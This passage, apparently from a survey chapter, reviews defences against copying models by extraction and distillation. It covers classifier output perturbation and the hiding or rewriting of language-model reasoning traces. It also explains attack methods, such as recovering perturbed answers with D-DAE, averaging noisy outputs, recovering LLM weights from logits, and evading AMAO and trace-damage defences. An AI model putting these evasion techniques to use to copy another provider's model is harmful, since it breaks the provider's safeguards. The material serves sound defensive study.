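An obvious precaution is to check who the customer is. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because copiers most often used these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. Such checks are fairly mild, because a start-up can usually show that it exists, and it gets a discount or special access in return. They can also help the insurance company, which could prove its business once and then use the service as heavily as it likes.

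If the provider checked every user's identity, it would hold identity documents alongside a record of what each person had asked, which for many people includes medical, legal and family problems. A breach would expose both. Some honest people have no accepted document, and others, such as a journalist working on a story about their own government, have good reason not to attach their name to their questions.

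Providers can already identify some of the people behind accounts without documents. Anthropic used request metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. But honest customers' requests carry the same kinds of metadata, so a provider that shares network addresses or payment details with other companies may be sharing information about identifiable people who have done nothing wrong.

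Resale limits how much identity checks help against organised copying. A check establishes who opened an account but not who is sending the requests, and a reseller can pay someone with genuine documents to open one. Checks still make accounts slower and more expensive to replace, which helps when a provider is closing thousands a week.

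## Changing a classifier's answers

Response alteration makes a classifier's answers less useful to someone trying to copy the model. The provider can alter answers for every client or only for clients a detector has flagged. The mildest forms leave out detail. Stronger forms return false probabilities but keep the correct top class, and the strongest return wrong labels.

Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, measure the change by adding up how far each probability moved:

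$$\lVert \hat{y} - y \rVert_1 = \sum_{k} |\hat{y}_k - y_k|$$

Here $y$ is the list the model computed and $\hat{y}$ is the list the client receives. The distortion is 0 if nothing changed and 2 if the provider moved all the probability from one class to another. It doesn't distinguish missing information from false information. For the earlier photo, the model computed probabilities of 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for lynx and 0.090 for dog. Returning only "cat" amounts to returning 1, 0 and 0, a distortion of 0.67. Returning 0.330, 0.245 and 0.425 has the same distortion but wrongly makes dog the most likely class.

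### Rounding, and returning only the label

Rounding the probabilities a classifier returns does little against most attacks. When Tramèr and colleagues solved equations to copy logistic regressions with several classes, rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than one using labels alone. Rounding worked better against the attack on decision trees, which used the exact probability to tell branches apart. With three or four decimal places, many branches looked the same, and the attack failed badly on most of the classification trees tested.

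A copier that trains a neural network needs even less precision. Rounded to one decimal place, the cat photo's answer becomes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which still shows that a lynx is the next best guess.

Returning only the label removes that information, but honest clients lose it too. Clients often use the top probability to spot images that the classifier was never meant to handle, and with labels alone they can do this no better than chance. A copier can still recover some of the information by averaging the labels of several distorted versions of each image, much as the adaptive attacker did against EDM. If seven versions come back as "cat" and three as "lynx", the image is probably near the border between them. In Tang and colleagues' test on a classifier of 256 everyday objects, averaging raised the copy's accuracy from 72.5% to 75.8%.

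### False probabilities with the right label

Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, keep the probabilities but make them misleading. Their "reverse sigmoid" changes each one by the formula

$$\hat{y}_j = \alpha\Big(y_j - \beta\big(s(\gamma\, s^{-1}(y_j)) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big), \qquad s(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

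The formula lowers probabilities above one half and raises those below it. The parameter $\beta$ sets the strength, $\gamma$ sets the shape of the curve, and $\alpha$ rescales the results so that they sum to 1. With $\beta = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, the probabilities for a photo change from 0.947 for cat, 0.047 for lynx and 0.006 for dog to 0.75, 0.12 and 0.13. The label is still "cat", but dog now ranks above lynx. The curve falls, rises and falls again, so two different original values can give the same result, and a copier can't simply invert the formula to recover the originals.

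Lee and colleagues want to force the copier to discard the probabilities. In their test on handwritten digits, a copier with true probabilities used 300 images to reach 97% agreement, while one with only labels used 19,200 to reach 96%. Their headline figure of "up to 64 times more queries" comes from this comparison, and it is the most such a defence could achieve on that task.

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, who devised KnockoffNet, later proposed a defence called Prediction Poisoning that interferes with how the copy learns. Each answer pushes the copy's weights $w$ in some direction, given by the gradient of its loss. The provider looks for an answer that pushes them as far as possible from the direction the true answer would give:

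$$\min_{\hat{y}}\; \cos\big(g(\hat{y}),\, g(y)\big), \qquad g(y) = \nabla_w \Big(-\sum_k y_k \ln p_k(x; w)\Big)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that the copy gives to class $k$. The cosine is lowest, at −1, when the two pushes are exactly opposite. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) describes a defense in which the provider returns a weighted average of the true answer and a poisonous one. The weight sets the trade-off between accuracy and protection.

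The provider doesn't have the copy's weights, so it has to compute the gradients on a stand-in model. Doing this for every query is also slow. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) replaces the original heuristic search with an algorithm that provably finds the best answer for a closely related goal.

### Wrong labels for suspicious queries

A provider that alters everyone's answers has to keep the changes mild, which limits the protection, as *D-ADD* points out. Kariyappa and Qureshi's defence, Adaptive Misinformation, therefore gives true answers to ordinary queries and wrong ones to queries that look out of place. It uses a second model, $m$, which learns to avoid the correct class $y$ by minimising

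$$-\ln\big(1 - m_y(x)\big)$$

The client receives a blend of the target model's answer $f(x)$ and the misleading one:

$$\hat{y} = a\,f(x) + (1-a)\,m(x), \qquad a = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\nu(y_{\max}-\tau)}}$$

If the target's top probability $y_{\max}$ is well above the threshold $\tau$, then $a$ is close to 1 and the client gets the true answer. If it is well below, the client gets the misleading one. The constant $\nu$ sets how sharply the blend changes. The provider also trains the target to spread its probability evenly over all classes on unrelated images, so that the top probability better distinguishes them from normal queries. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* applies a version of the reverse sigmoid to the uncertain answers, so it doesn't need a second model.

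On a classifier of 17 kinds of flower, Adaptive Misinformation limited the copy's accuracy to 14.3%, compared with 63.6% for Prediction Poisoning, with the defended model about 91% accurate in both cases. Kariyappa and Qureshi report that honest clients lose less than half a percentage point of accuracy. Tang and colleagues measured losses of 0.8 to 1.5 points on four other classifiers, using honest images from the same collections as the training images. A client whose images differ from the training images, for example because of an old scanner, would presumably lose more. Raising the threshold makes copying harder but lowers the accuracy that clients get. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), a paper on copying from labels, also reports this trade-off.

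Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *QUEEN*, try to make the copy learn backwards. For a network that ends in a softmax and trains with cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the logits is $p - y$, the copy's current probabilities minus the ones in the answer. If the provider returns

$$\hat{y} = 2p - y$$

the gradient becomes $p - (2p - y) = -(p - y)$, exactly the reverse of the correct one.

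Suppose the true answer is 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the half-trained copy currently gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The formula gives 0.335, 0.355 and 0.310. This altered answer lowers the copy's score for "cat" by as much as the true answer would have raised it, and its top class is "lynx". If the formula produces a negative number, the provider returns the valid list of probabilities that points most nearly in the same direction. The provider estimates $p$ by averaging several models trained on parts of its own data.

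QUEEN starts reversing answers for a class when a client's queries have covered too much of the region where that class's training images lie. Heavy honest use can also trigger this. On CIFAR-10, a copy trained on the answers as given reached only 10% accuracy, the same as guessing among ten classes. But a copy trained on the labels and not the probabilities reached 81.2%, compared with 83.8% without the defence. The defence lowered the accuracy of the model that clients queried by about as much, from 92.7% to 90.0%.

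### Recovering the original answers

A copier who suspects tampering can also try to undo it. An attack called D-DAE first uses a classifier, trained on examples of altered answers, to identify which defence the provider is using. The copier then trains small models and applies the same defence to their answers, which produces many pairs of clean and altered answers. These pairs are used to train a second network to turn altered answers back into clean ones.

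ModelGuard's stronger version tries to make this impossible by limiting what the altered answers reveal about the originals. Its objective is

$$\min_{\hat{Y}}\; I(Y; \hat{Y}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \hat{y}_i - y_i \rVert_1 \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and the same top class for every } i$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much the altered answers $\hat{Y}$ reduce a copier's uncertainty about the clean answers $Y$. It is zero if the altered answers reveal nothing about the clean ones. Tang and colleagues prove that if enough uncertainty remains, no recovery method can bring the average squared error below a certain level, however much computing power the copier has.

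In practice, ModelGuard returns the same answer to many different queries. The provider keeps a list of stored answers for each top class. When the model computes a new answer, the provider returns the first stored answer within distance $\varepsilon$ of it. If there is none, the provider returns the new answer unchanged and stores it. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the model gave the first cat photo probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A later photo with probabilities of 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006 is 0.56 away, so it gets the first photo's answer, and the copier can't tell which of the two the model computed.

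The provider returns the first match because the nearest one might change as the list grows. When Tang and colleagues used the nearest match instead and sent 50,000 queries twice, 2,335 answers changed. Averaging the two versions of those answers reduced the copier's error on them by about a third.

The table gives the accuracy of KnockoffNet copies of the 256-class classifier after 50,000 queries. The target itself was 85.7% accurate.

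| Copy's accuracy (%) | Answers used as given | Labels only | D-DAE | Best attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 83.0 | 72.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Rounding to one decimal | 79.5 | 72.5 | 75.2 | 81.8 |
| Returning only the label | 72.5 | 72.5 | 73.2 | 75.8 |
| Reverse sigmoid | 76.9 | 72.5 | 80.8 | 82.8 |
| Prediction Poisoning | 66.2 | 72.5 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 76.2 | 67.2 | 77.4 | 82.8 |
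| ModelGuard (stronger version) | 71.7 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 75.2 |

D-DAE undid most of the effect of Prediction Poisoning. The last column is too pessimistic and is best read as a worst case. For most of the defences, it comes from an attack that Tang and colleagues built, which averages all the clean answers that could have led to an altered one. To keep the search manageable, they looked only near the true clean answer, which a real copier wouldn't have.

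The "labels only" column shows a problem that is harder to get around. Any defence that preserves the label shares the Nasty Teacher's weakness, and here a copier using only the labels can still reach 72.5%. A weaker version of ModelGuard held a copier who trusted the answers to 56.0%, but that copier could have done 16 points better by discarding the probabilities.

The protection this floor allows depends on the task. For a classifier of 200 bird species, a copy trained on labels alone was 49.1% accurate, compared with 71.3% for one trained on probabilities. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the figures were 83.5% and 87.3%, so a defense that leaves the labels unchanged can do little to reduce a copy's accuracy there.

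ModelGuard therefore protects a model about as well as returning only the label does, but it lets honest clients keep some of the probability information. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.75 or less, they could still use the top probability to spot unsuitable images fairly well, with an AUROC of at least 0.8.

### One false answer in sixteen

To make a copy less accurate than one trained on correct labels alone, the provider has to return some wrong labels. Jiang and colleagues' AMAO does this only to flagged clients, falsifying one answer in each group of $M$ queries. In their main tests, $M$ was 16.

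Falsifying an answer does the most damage when the target model predicts it with very high confidence. AMAO therefore looks for the query with the largest gap between the model's highest and lowest class probabilities, and returns the least likely class as the label. If the API returns probabilities, AMAO swaps the highest and the lowest.

The difficulty is that queries arrive one at a time, and the provider can't take back an answer it has already sent. This is the classic problem of optimal stopping, often told as a story about an employer who must accept or reject each applicant on the spot. The solution is to let the first $r-1$ queries pass while noting their largest gap, then choose the next query that beats it. If none does, AMAO falsifies the last answer in the group. If the queries come in random order, the chance of choosing the one with the largest gap is

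$$P(r) = \frac{r-1}{M} \sum_{i=r}^{M} \frac{1}{i-1}$$

The best query is in position $i$ with probability $1/M$. The provider reaches it only if the largest gap among the $i-1$ earlier queries was in the first $r-1$, which has probability $(r-1)/(i-1)$. For large $M$, the best $r$ is about $M/e$.

For $M = 16$, $M/e$ is 5.9, so $r$ is 6 and the provider lets five queries pass:

$$P(6) = \frac{5}{16}\left(\frac{1}{5} + \frac{1}{6} + \dots + \frac{1}{15}\right) \approx 0.386$$

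AMAO picks the best query 38.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for a random choice. Letting six queries pass would raise that to 38.8%.

The rule has a weakness that Jiang and colleagues don't test. It never falsifies the first five answers in a group, and it falsifies the sixteenth in the third of groups where the largest gap is among the first five. A copier who worked out where the groups begin could exploit this further by starting each group with an unmistakable image. Few later queries would have a larger gap, so the false answer would nearly always be the last, and the copier could discard it.

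### Giving similar images the same false answer

Copiers who alter a few real images send many nearly identical queries. If the API labels one picture of a 7 as "7" and a nearly identical one as "2", the copier knows something is wrong and can discard the answer or ask again from another account. AMAO therefore has to give the same false answer to similar queries.

The method uses a perceptual hash, a short code that stays nearly the same when an image changes slightly. A cryptographic hash would be useless here because changing one pixel changes the whole code. To compute the perceptual hash, the method shrinks the image and converts it to greyscale. A discrete cosine transform then describes the result as a sum of light and dark waves, and the method keeps only the 64 values for the broadest waves, which capture the general layout. Each value becomes a 1 if it is above the average and a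 0 otherwise.

The provider stores this 64-bit code with each false answer. When a flagged client sends an image whose code is close enough to a stored one, the provider returns the stored false answer. Jiang and colleagues report that this method recognised altered, rotated and shifted versions of an image with high accuracy. They also found that D-DAE weakened AMAO only to some extent. Only flagged clients get the stored answers, however, so a copier with a second, unflagged account can still compare the two accounts' answers.

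Chakraborty and colleagues' RADEP adds random noise to the probabilities:

$$\hat{P}(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x) + \delta, \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \epsilon)$$

The noise level $\epsilon$ has three settings, and the one used depends on how suspicious the query looks. Even the lowest setting adds some noise, so every honest client gets slightly wrong probabilities. Highly suspicious queries also get flipped labels or redistributed probabilities.

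If RADEP draws new noise each time, a copier can send the same image repeatedly and average the answers. Averaging $n$ answers divides the noise's standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$, so 100 repeats reduce it from 0.2 to 0.02. The copier may not need the repeats. The cross-entropy loss is linear in the answer's probabilities, so noise that averages zero also adds zero to the loss on average. It makes training less steady but doesn't bias the copy. Computing the noise from the image with a fixed function would make repeats useless, but slightly shifted images would get around that unless the provider also used something like AMAO's hash.

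### An honest clinic that is flagged by mistake

Suppose a clinic sends photographs of patients' retinas to a classifier that gives the probability of an eye disease. The classifier labels a photograph "disease" when the probability is above 50%, but the clinic refers every patient above 10% because missing a case is much worse than checking a healthy patient. The clinic's old camera makes its photographs look unusual, so the provider wrongly flags the clinic.

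The table shows what the clinic would receive for two patients. It assumes the same reverse-sigmoid settings as before and, for ModelGuard, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 and a first stored "no disease" answer of 0.04.

| Defence | True probability 0.02 | True probability 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.36, referred |
| Rounding to one decimal | 0.0 | 0.4, referred |
| Returning only the label | "No disease" | "No disease" |
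| Reverse sigmoid | 0.13, wrongly referred | 0.38, referred |
| ModelGuard | 0.04 | 0.04, missed |
| AMAO, if it falsifies this answer | 0.98, wrongly referred | 0.64, referred |

If the API returns only the label, the clinic can't apply its threshold, but it can see this and choose another service. The reverse sigmoid never returns less than 0.13 at these settings, so the clinic would refer every patient and would probably notice soon.

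ModelGuard's answers are more dangerous because they look plausible. With only two classes, any two answers with the same label are at most 1 apart, so every patient below 50% gets the same 0.04. The label still matches the classifier's original one, so Tang and colleagues' accuracy measure would show no loss. A smaller $\varepsilon$ helps, but even at 0.2 a probability can be off by 0.1, which is as large as the clinic's threshold.

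With AMAO, a clinic that sends 160 photographs a week would get about ten reversed answers. The rule is more likely to reverse the clearest cases, so it could report a patient with obvious disease as almost certainly healthy. Retina photographs also look much alike once shrunk to a rough pattern of light and dark, so the perceptual hash might well give one patient's false answer to others.

The clinic would avoid these problems if the provider openly refused to serve it. It would lose the service, perhaps at a bad moment, but a doctor could read the photographs instead. The argument for changing answers secretly is that a copier who is refused keeps the good answers already collected and opens another account, while one who doesn't notice the changes wastes queries and trains on bad data.

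Silent alteration depends on the copier not noticing. Jiang and colleagues say it is unrealistic for an attacker to check altered answers by hand, but a copier can automate the check with a few clear images whose labels it already knows. AMAO falsifies one answer in every group of 16, and any 31 queries in a row contain at least one complete group, so a flagged copier who sends 31 such images in a row is certain to receive a false answer. The clinic could run the same test, but it most likely checked the service before relying on it, when its account was not yet flagged. Customers who trust the provider can therefore easily miss false answers that a copier would detect.

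A provider could instead openly refuse an image and tell the user that it is unlike those the classifier was trained on. This would usefully warn the clinic about its camera. A KnockoffNet copier would get no label for that image, but could leave it out and keep a clean training set, which a false answer would have spoiled. For a medical service, the warning seems worth the weaker protection against copying.

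## Withholding and rewriting a language model's reasoning

A classifier's answer is so short that almost any change affects something the client paid for. A language model that reasons gives the provider more output to withhold or change, because it writes a long reasoning trace before its final answer and many clients need only the answer. The provider can hide the trace, summarise it, or alter it so that a copycat model trained on it learns less.

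### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems often used to test language models, includes a question about 12 circus dogs. Half of them stand on their back legs and half on all fours, and the model has to count the paws on the ground. A copy trained only on the answer, 36, might learn to triple the number of dogs, which fails when the split is uneven. The reasoning trace shows the method: 6 dogs with 2 paws down make 12, 6 dogs with 4 make 24, and the total is 36.

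A reasoning trace also gives someone copying the model far more tokens to train on, perhaps 2,000 compared with two for the answer alone. Much of the trace is filler, but some tokens record decisions, such as which part of the problem to solve first or when to go back and check.

*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI trained models on coding and defensive security work. Models that learned from exact traces did better than models that learned from high-level summaries, even after both had some reinforcement learning, so hiding the exact traces makes copying less effective. A copier may still learn from summaries, because a summary good enough to help a user follow the reasoning also names the main steps, and a capable copy can probably fill in many of the others.

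Copiers seem to consider reasoning traces worth some effort to obtain. Anthropic reported that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's traces in a later phase of its campaign. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B also suggests that traces are valuable. DeepSeek made it by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on output from its much larger R1, and it answers about 90% of GSM8K questions correctly. It is the main target model, or teacher, in all the experiments on altered traces below.

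### Withholding probabilities, and withholding the trace

Some language-model APIs have returned token probabilities along with the text. These soft labels help a copier for the same reasons a classifier's probabilities do, but they can also reveal part of the model itself. A language model computes its logits by multiplying an internal list of numbers by a matrix with one row per token. If the internal list has 4,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, complete lists of logits can vary in only 4,000 independent directions. Someone who collects enough complete lists can work out the length of the internal list and learn something about the matrix. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that an attacker can recover weights this way without training a copy.

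A provider can prevent this by returning no probabilities, or only those of a few likely tokens. Clients then lose a way to judge how sure the model was. The restriction does little against ordinary distillation of language models, which needs only the model's output text.

Some providers now hide their models' reasoning traces. According to the newsletter Interconnects, OpenAI hides them by default, and Google showed Gemini's at first but soon stopped, probably for fear of distillation. O'Shei reports that OpenAI says it guards exact traces because they pass on abilities such as offensive hacking. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) argues more broadly on safety grounds that companies have released copied models without safeguards to match the models' abilities.

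A provider can show a summary of the trace instead of hiding it completely. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) object in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that summaries can leave out key steps or add claims that weren't in the original. A provider can also encrypt the trace so that the client can't read it. The client's software stores the encrypted trace and sends it back with the next request, so that the model can continue a long task from its earlier reasoning. People have still recovered hidden reasoning through APIs, including in the campaign that OpenAI described in September 2026.

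### Antidistillation Sampling

A provider that wants to keep showing reasoning traces can try to make them bad training data. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) does this as the teacher model generates text, by shifting the choice of each token towards ones that would harm the performance of a student model trained on them.

As in Zhan and colleagues' method, a small open model, here called the proxy, stands in for the copier's unknown student. Let $\theta_P$ be the proxy's weights and $\ell(\theta_P)$ its loss on a task that the provider wants to protect, such as a set of maths problems. Training the proxy on a token $x$ moves its weights a small distance $\eta$ in the direction that makes $x$ likelier. This changes the task loss by about

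$$\eta\,\big\langle \nabla \ell(\theta_P),\ \nabla \ln p(x;\theta_P) \big\rangle$$

A positive result means that learning this token makes the proxy worse at the task. Computing it directly would take a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary. But the same inner product also gives the rate at which $\ln p(x)$ changes when the weights move along $\nabla\ell$. The provider can therefore compute $g = \nabla\ell(\theta_P)$ once, make a slightly damaged version of the proxy, and compare the two versions at each step:

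$$\hat\Delta(x) = \frac{\ln p(x;\theta_P + \epsilon g) - \ln p(x;\theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

Tokens that the damaged proxy finds likelier than the healthy one get a bonus. With teacher weights $\theta_T$ and temperature $\tau$, the teacher picks its next token with probability

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\ln p(x;\theta_T) + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(x)\Big)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength, $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1, and every probability depends on the text so far.

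Suppose the temperature is 1 and the teacher would write "so" with probability 0.6 and "thus" with probability 0.4. If the bonus $\lambda\hat\Delta$ is −0.5 for "so" and +0.5 for "thus", the probabilities become 0.36 and 0.64. Either word fits, so the reader loses nothing. But the rule sets no upper limit on the bonus. A token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a bonus of 8 would appear three times in four if the other tokens got no bonus. Such an unlikely token is often nonsense in its context.

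That probably explains the traces Savani and colleagues print. At a setting where the teacher still gets 82% of answers right, the example reads almost normally. At 71%, the trace repeats the word "fiber" and includes an apology for not being able to help with painting charges, followed by a correct solution to the problem. At 28%, much of the trace is gibberish.

They used Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and Llama-3.2-3B, from a different family, as the student, and tested on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. With the teacher at about 70% accuracy, training on its traces left the student worse than before. Raising the temperature instead, until the student did equally badly, left the teacher at 20%. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) describe a similar advantage over temperature in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, but point out that the method is useful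 only if the teacher stays accurate.

It is hard to weaken the student much without also weakening the teacher. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-then-Edit*, ran Antidistillation Sampling on GSM8K at a setting that cut the Llama student's accuracy from 66.3% to 28.4%. The teacher's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.7%, a loss of about a fifth of its correct answers, which few paying customers would accept. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, used a gentler setting that kept the teacher at 89.7%, but their student still reached 61.0%.

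Hartman and colleagues tested a copier who filters out damaged traces, which Savani and colleagues did not. They found that asking again and removing repetitive answers clearly helped the student. Dao and colleagues' copier instead dropped the fifth of the traces with the highest perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. That changed the student's accuracy by less than 3 points in either direction. The two results are consistent if the main damage is repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict and a filter for high perplexity would miss it. In line with this, Hartman and colleagues found that the altered traces had lower perplexity than normal ones on GSM8K.

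### Training the disruption into the teacher

Antidistillation Sampling is slow because it runs two versions of a proxy for every token. In Dao and colleagues' test, the teacher took 25.8 seconds to produce a batch of text on its own and 89.2 seconds with Antidistillation Sampling. With their own method, Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters (CALA), it took 31.5 seconds, because CALA does most of its computation in advance.

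CALA leaves the teacher's weights alone and trains a small added network, the adapter $A$. The adapter reads the teacher's last internal state $h_t$ and adds a correction to the original logits $\tilde z_t$:

$$z_t = \tilde z_t + \delta\, A(h_t)$$

The provider can set $\delta$ anywhere from 0, which gives the original teacher, to 1.

During training, the provider temporarily moves a proxy's weights in the direction that makes it worse at predicting the teacher's traces. The adapter then learns to move the teacher's probabilities towards those of the worsened proxy. It does this only among the tokens to which the proxy assigns the highest probabilities, which should prevent most nonsensical output, and it does so most strongly where the proxy's predictions are uncertain. Two other loss terms keep the teacher close to its original behaviour.

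These aims can conflict, so CALA adjusts the weight on disruption at each training step. If $g_u$ is the gradient for usefulness and $g_a$ the gradient for disruption, the weight is essentially

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \kappa - \frac{\langle g_u, g_a\rangle}{\lVert g_a\rVert^2}\right)$$

When $\kappa$ is 1, the weight is 0.6 if the usefulness gradient already goes 0.4 of the way in the disruptive direction, and 1.4 if it goes 0.4 of the way in the opposite direction. The combined update therefore always contains at least a set amount of disruption.

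The table shows Dao and colleagues' results on GSM8K for a Llama-3.2-3B student, with and without the perplexity filter.

| Teacher's accuracy | Student, CALA (%) | Student, CALA, filtered (%) | Student, Antidistillation Sampling (%) | Student, Antidistillation Sampling, filtered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% | 55.5 | 56.4 | 61.0 | 59.6 |
| About 84% | 50.8 | 54.0 | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| About 79% | 47.3 | 51.8 | 50.4 | 50.0 |
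| About 65% | 34.2 | 44.6 | 38.6 | 41.3 |

CALA protects somewhat better against a copier who uses every trace. If the copier filters the traces, that advantage shrinks at the two gentler settings and reverses at the other two. In the last row, dropping a fifth of the traces raised the student's accuracy by more than 10 points, so a minority of odd traces probably caused much of the accuracy loss. These figures come from single runs, and Dao and colleagues didn't test a copier who paraphrases the traces.

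On MATH, CALA also did better while the teacher stayed accurate, but the differences were small on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. GPT-4o mini rated CALA's traces as more fluent than those from Antidistillation Sampling on GSM8K and MMLU, but fluent reasoning can still be wrong. In a blind check of 100 GSM8K traces, 36 of CALA's 50 were strictly valid, compared with 31 of the 50 from Antidistillation Sampling, a difference that could easily be chance. The check included no traces from the undefended teacher, so it can't show how many of the faults the defences caused.

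### Rewriting a finished trace

Changing the trace after the teacher has finished avoids the loss of accuracy, because the provider can leave the final answer unchanged. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) instruct a second language model to rewrite each trace so that it keeps the answer and the meaning but is less useful for training.

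They also automate the search for good instructions. One language model proposes several, and the provider tests each by rewriting a set of traces and training proxy students on the result. The score of an instruction $p$ is the average drop it causes:

$$f(p) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\big[\mathrm{Acc}(s_{\text{clean}}) - \mathrm{Acc}(s_p)\big]$$

where $S$ is the set of proxies, and $s_{\text{clean}}$ and $s_p$ are the same proxy trained on original and rewritten traces. The scores go back to the proposing model, which uses them to write better instructions. Ma and colleagues also tried using gradients to choose replacement tokens, but this took more computation and worked less well.

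The best instructions brought students below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH. The largest reduction was 61.3%, presumably meaning percentage points. The students were Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the more capable ones lost more.

The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH, but these gains are weak evidence of what a real provider could expect. The rewriter, gpt-oss-120b, is far larger than the 7-billion-parameter teacher and corrected its mistakes. A company with one of the strongest models has no better model to correct that model's mistakes. And since gpt-oss-120b is openly available, a copier in this experiment could have ignored the teacher and trained on the rewriter's reasoning.

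Ma and colleagues tested copiers who adapt. One paraphrased the traces before training, and another gave more weight to the most informative steps. Both ended up with worse student models than a copier who used the traces unchanged. The paraphrasing was done with Parrot, a 2021 tool that tended to break up the structure of the reasoning. A copier today could ask a strong open model to write a clean solution from the question and the answer, which would be a much harder test.

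### Removing the sentences that steer the reasoning

Hartman and colleagues worry that users and copiers will notice a defence that garbles the text. Their method, Thought Anchor Removals (TARS), only deletes sentences. It looks for "thought anchors", sentences that strongly influence the rest of the trace, such as a plan or a remark that the last step was wrong.

TARS finds them using the teacher's attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text when choosing the next token. Some parts of the network repeatedly draw on the same few sentences, and a sentence scores highly if later ones draw on it through those parts. TARS then sorts the sentences by type and deletes expressions of uncertainty first, then plans, then self-checks, starting with the highest-scoring sentences of each type. It keeps the problem statement and the final answer.

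Hartman and colleagues used two teachers, the usual 7-billion-parameter one and Gemma 3 12B, with students of 1 to 3 billion parameters. They tested on GSM8K, MATH and two other sets, and the students generally did worse as TARS removed more sentences. Removing sentences can't change the teacher's accuracy, but it makes the traces harder to read. The table shows how another language model, Qwen3 8B, rated the 7-billion-parameter teacher's traces for coherence, fluency and completeness, where higher is better.

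| Sentences removed, at most | Rating on MATH | Rating on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.62 | 4.89 |
| 5 | 4.34 | 4.68 |
| 10 | 4.05 | 3.12 |
| 15 | 3.32 | 1.73 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 1.16 |
| 30 | 2.56 | 1.06 |

When TARS deletes five sentences from a reasoning trace, the gaps are hard to notice, but deleting twenty ruins a GSM8K trace, probably because the solutions are short and little else is left. TARS isn't always harder to notice than Antidistillation Sampling. On MATH, the mildest version of Antidistillation Sampling got a rating of 4.44, slightly above TARS with five deletions, and lowered the teacher's accuracy by less than a point. On GSM8K, even the mildest version that Hartman and colleagues tried cut the teacher's accuracy from 88.9% to 38.6%, so TARS compares better there.

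One test of TARS simulated a copier who asks each question four times and keeps the longest answer, which should have lost the least text. This didn't help and sometimes made the student model worse. The copier would probably do better by asking another model to restore the missing sentences, because TARS tends to delete sentences with no facts or calculations specific to the problem, and those are the easiest to reconstruct.

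### Rebuilding the trace from an outline

Li and colleagues' method, Answer-then-Edit, changes both the structure and the wording of the reasoning but keeps the final answer. A small model reduces the finished trace to an outline in which each step lists the earlier steps it depends on. A simple program then merges the steps into blocks of up to four. Finally, the teacher model turns the blocks back into prose, with instructions to write densely and leave out step-by-step derivations.

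For the circus dogs problem, the outline has seven steps and the merged version has three blocks. The first block describes the dogs, the second contains all the arithmetic, and the third states the answer.

| Accuracy (%) | No defence | Antidistillation Sampling | Answer-then-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: teacher | 90.7 | 71.7 | 90.7 |
| GSM8K: Llama-3.2-3B student | 66.3 | 28.4 | 19.0 |
| GSM8K: Qwen2.5-1.5B student | 74.2 | 38.9 | 11.2 |
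| MATH: teacher | 73.2 | 56.5 | 73.2 |
| MATH: Llama-3.2-3B student | 15.7 | 10.1 | 8.7 |
| MATH: Qwen2.5-1.5B student | 44.3 | 24.6 | 12.5 |
| MMLU-Pro: teacher | 50.8 | 33.8 | 50.8 |
| MMLU-Pro: Llama-3.2-3B student | 30.1 | 19.4 | 9.0 |
| MMLU-Pro: Qwen2.5-1.5B student | 31.3 | 20.6 | 12.0 |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. Two other student models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, showed the same pattern. The editing roughly doubles the time needed to produce an answer.

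This method has the best reported results of the five, but it isn't clear why it works so well. Li and colleagues' edited trace for the circus dogs is as plain as the original and contains every calculation. But for a question about which cells in the eye respond to dim light, the original trace goes through all ten options in turn, while the edited one goes almost straight to the right answer. A student that learns to skip such checks might well do worse on new questions. Removing the merging stage raised the Qwen student's GSM8K accuracy from 11.2% to 29.0%, so the order and grouping of steps seem to matter too.

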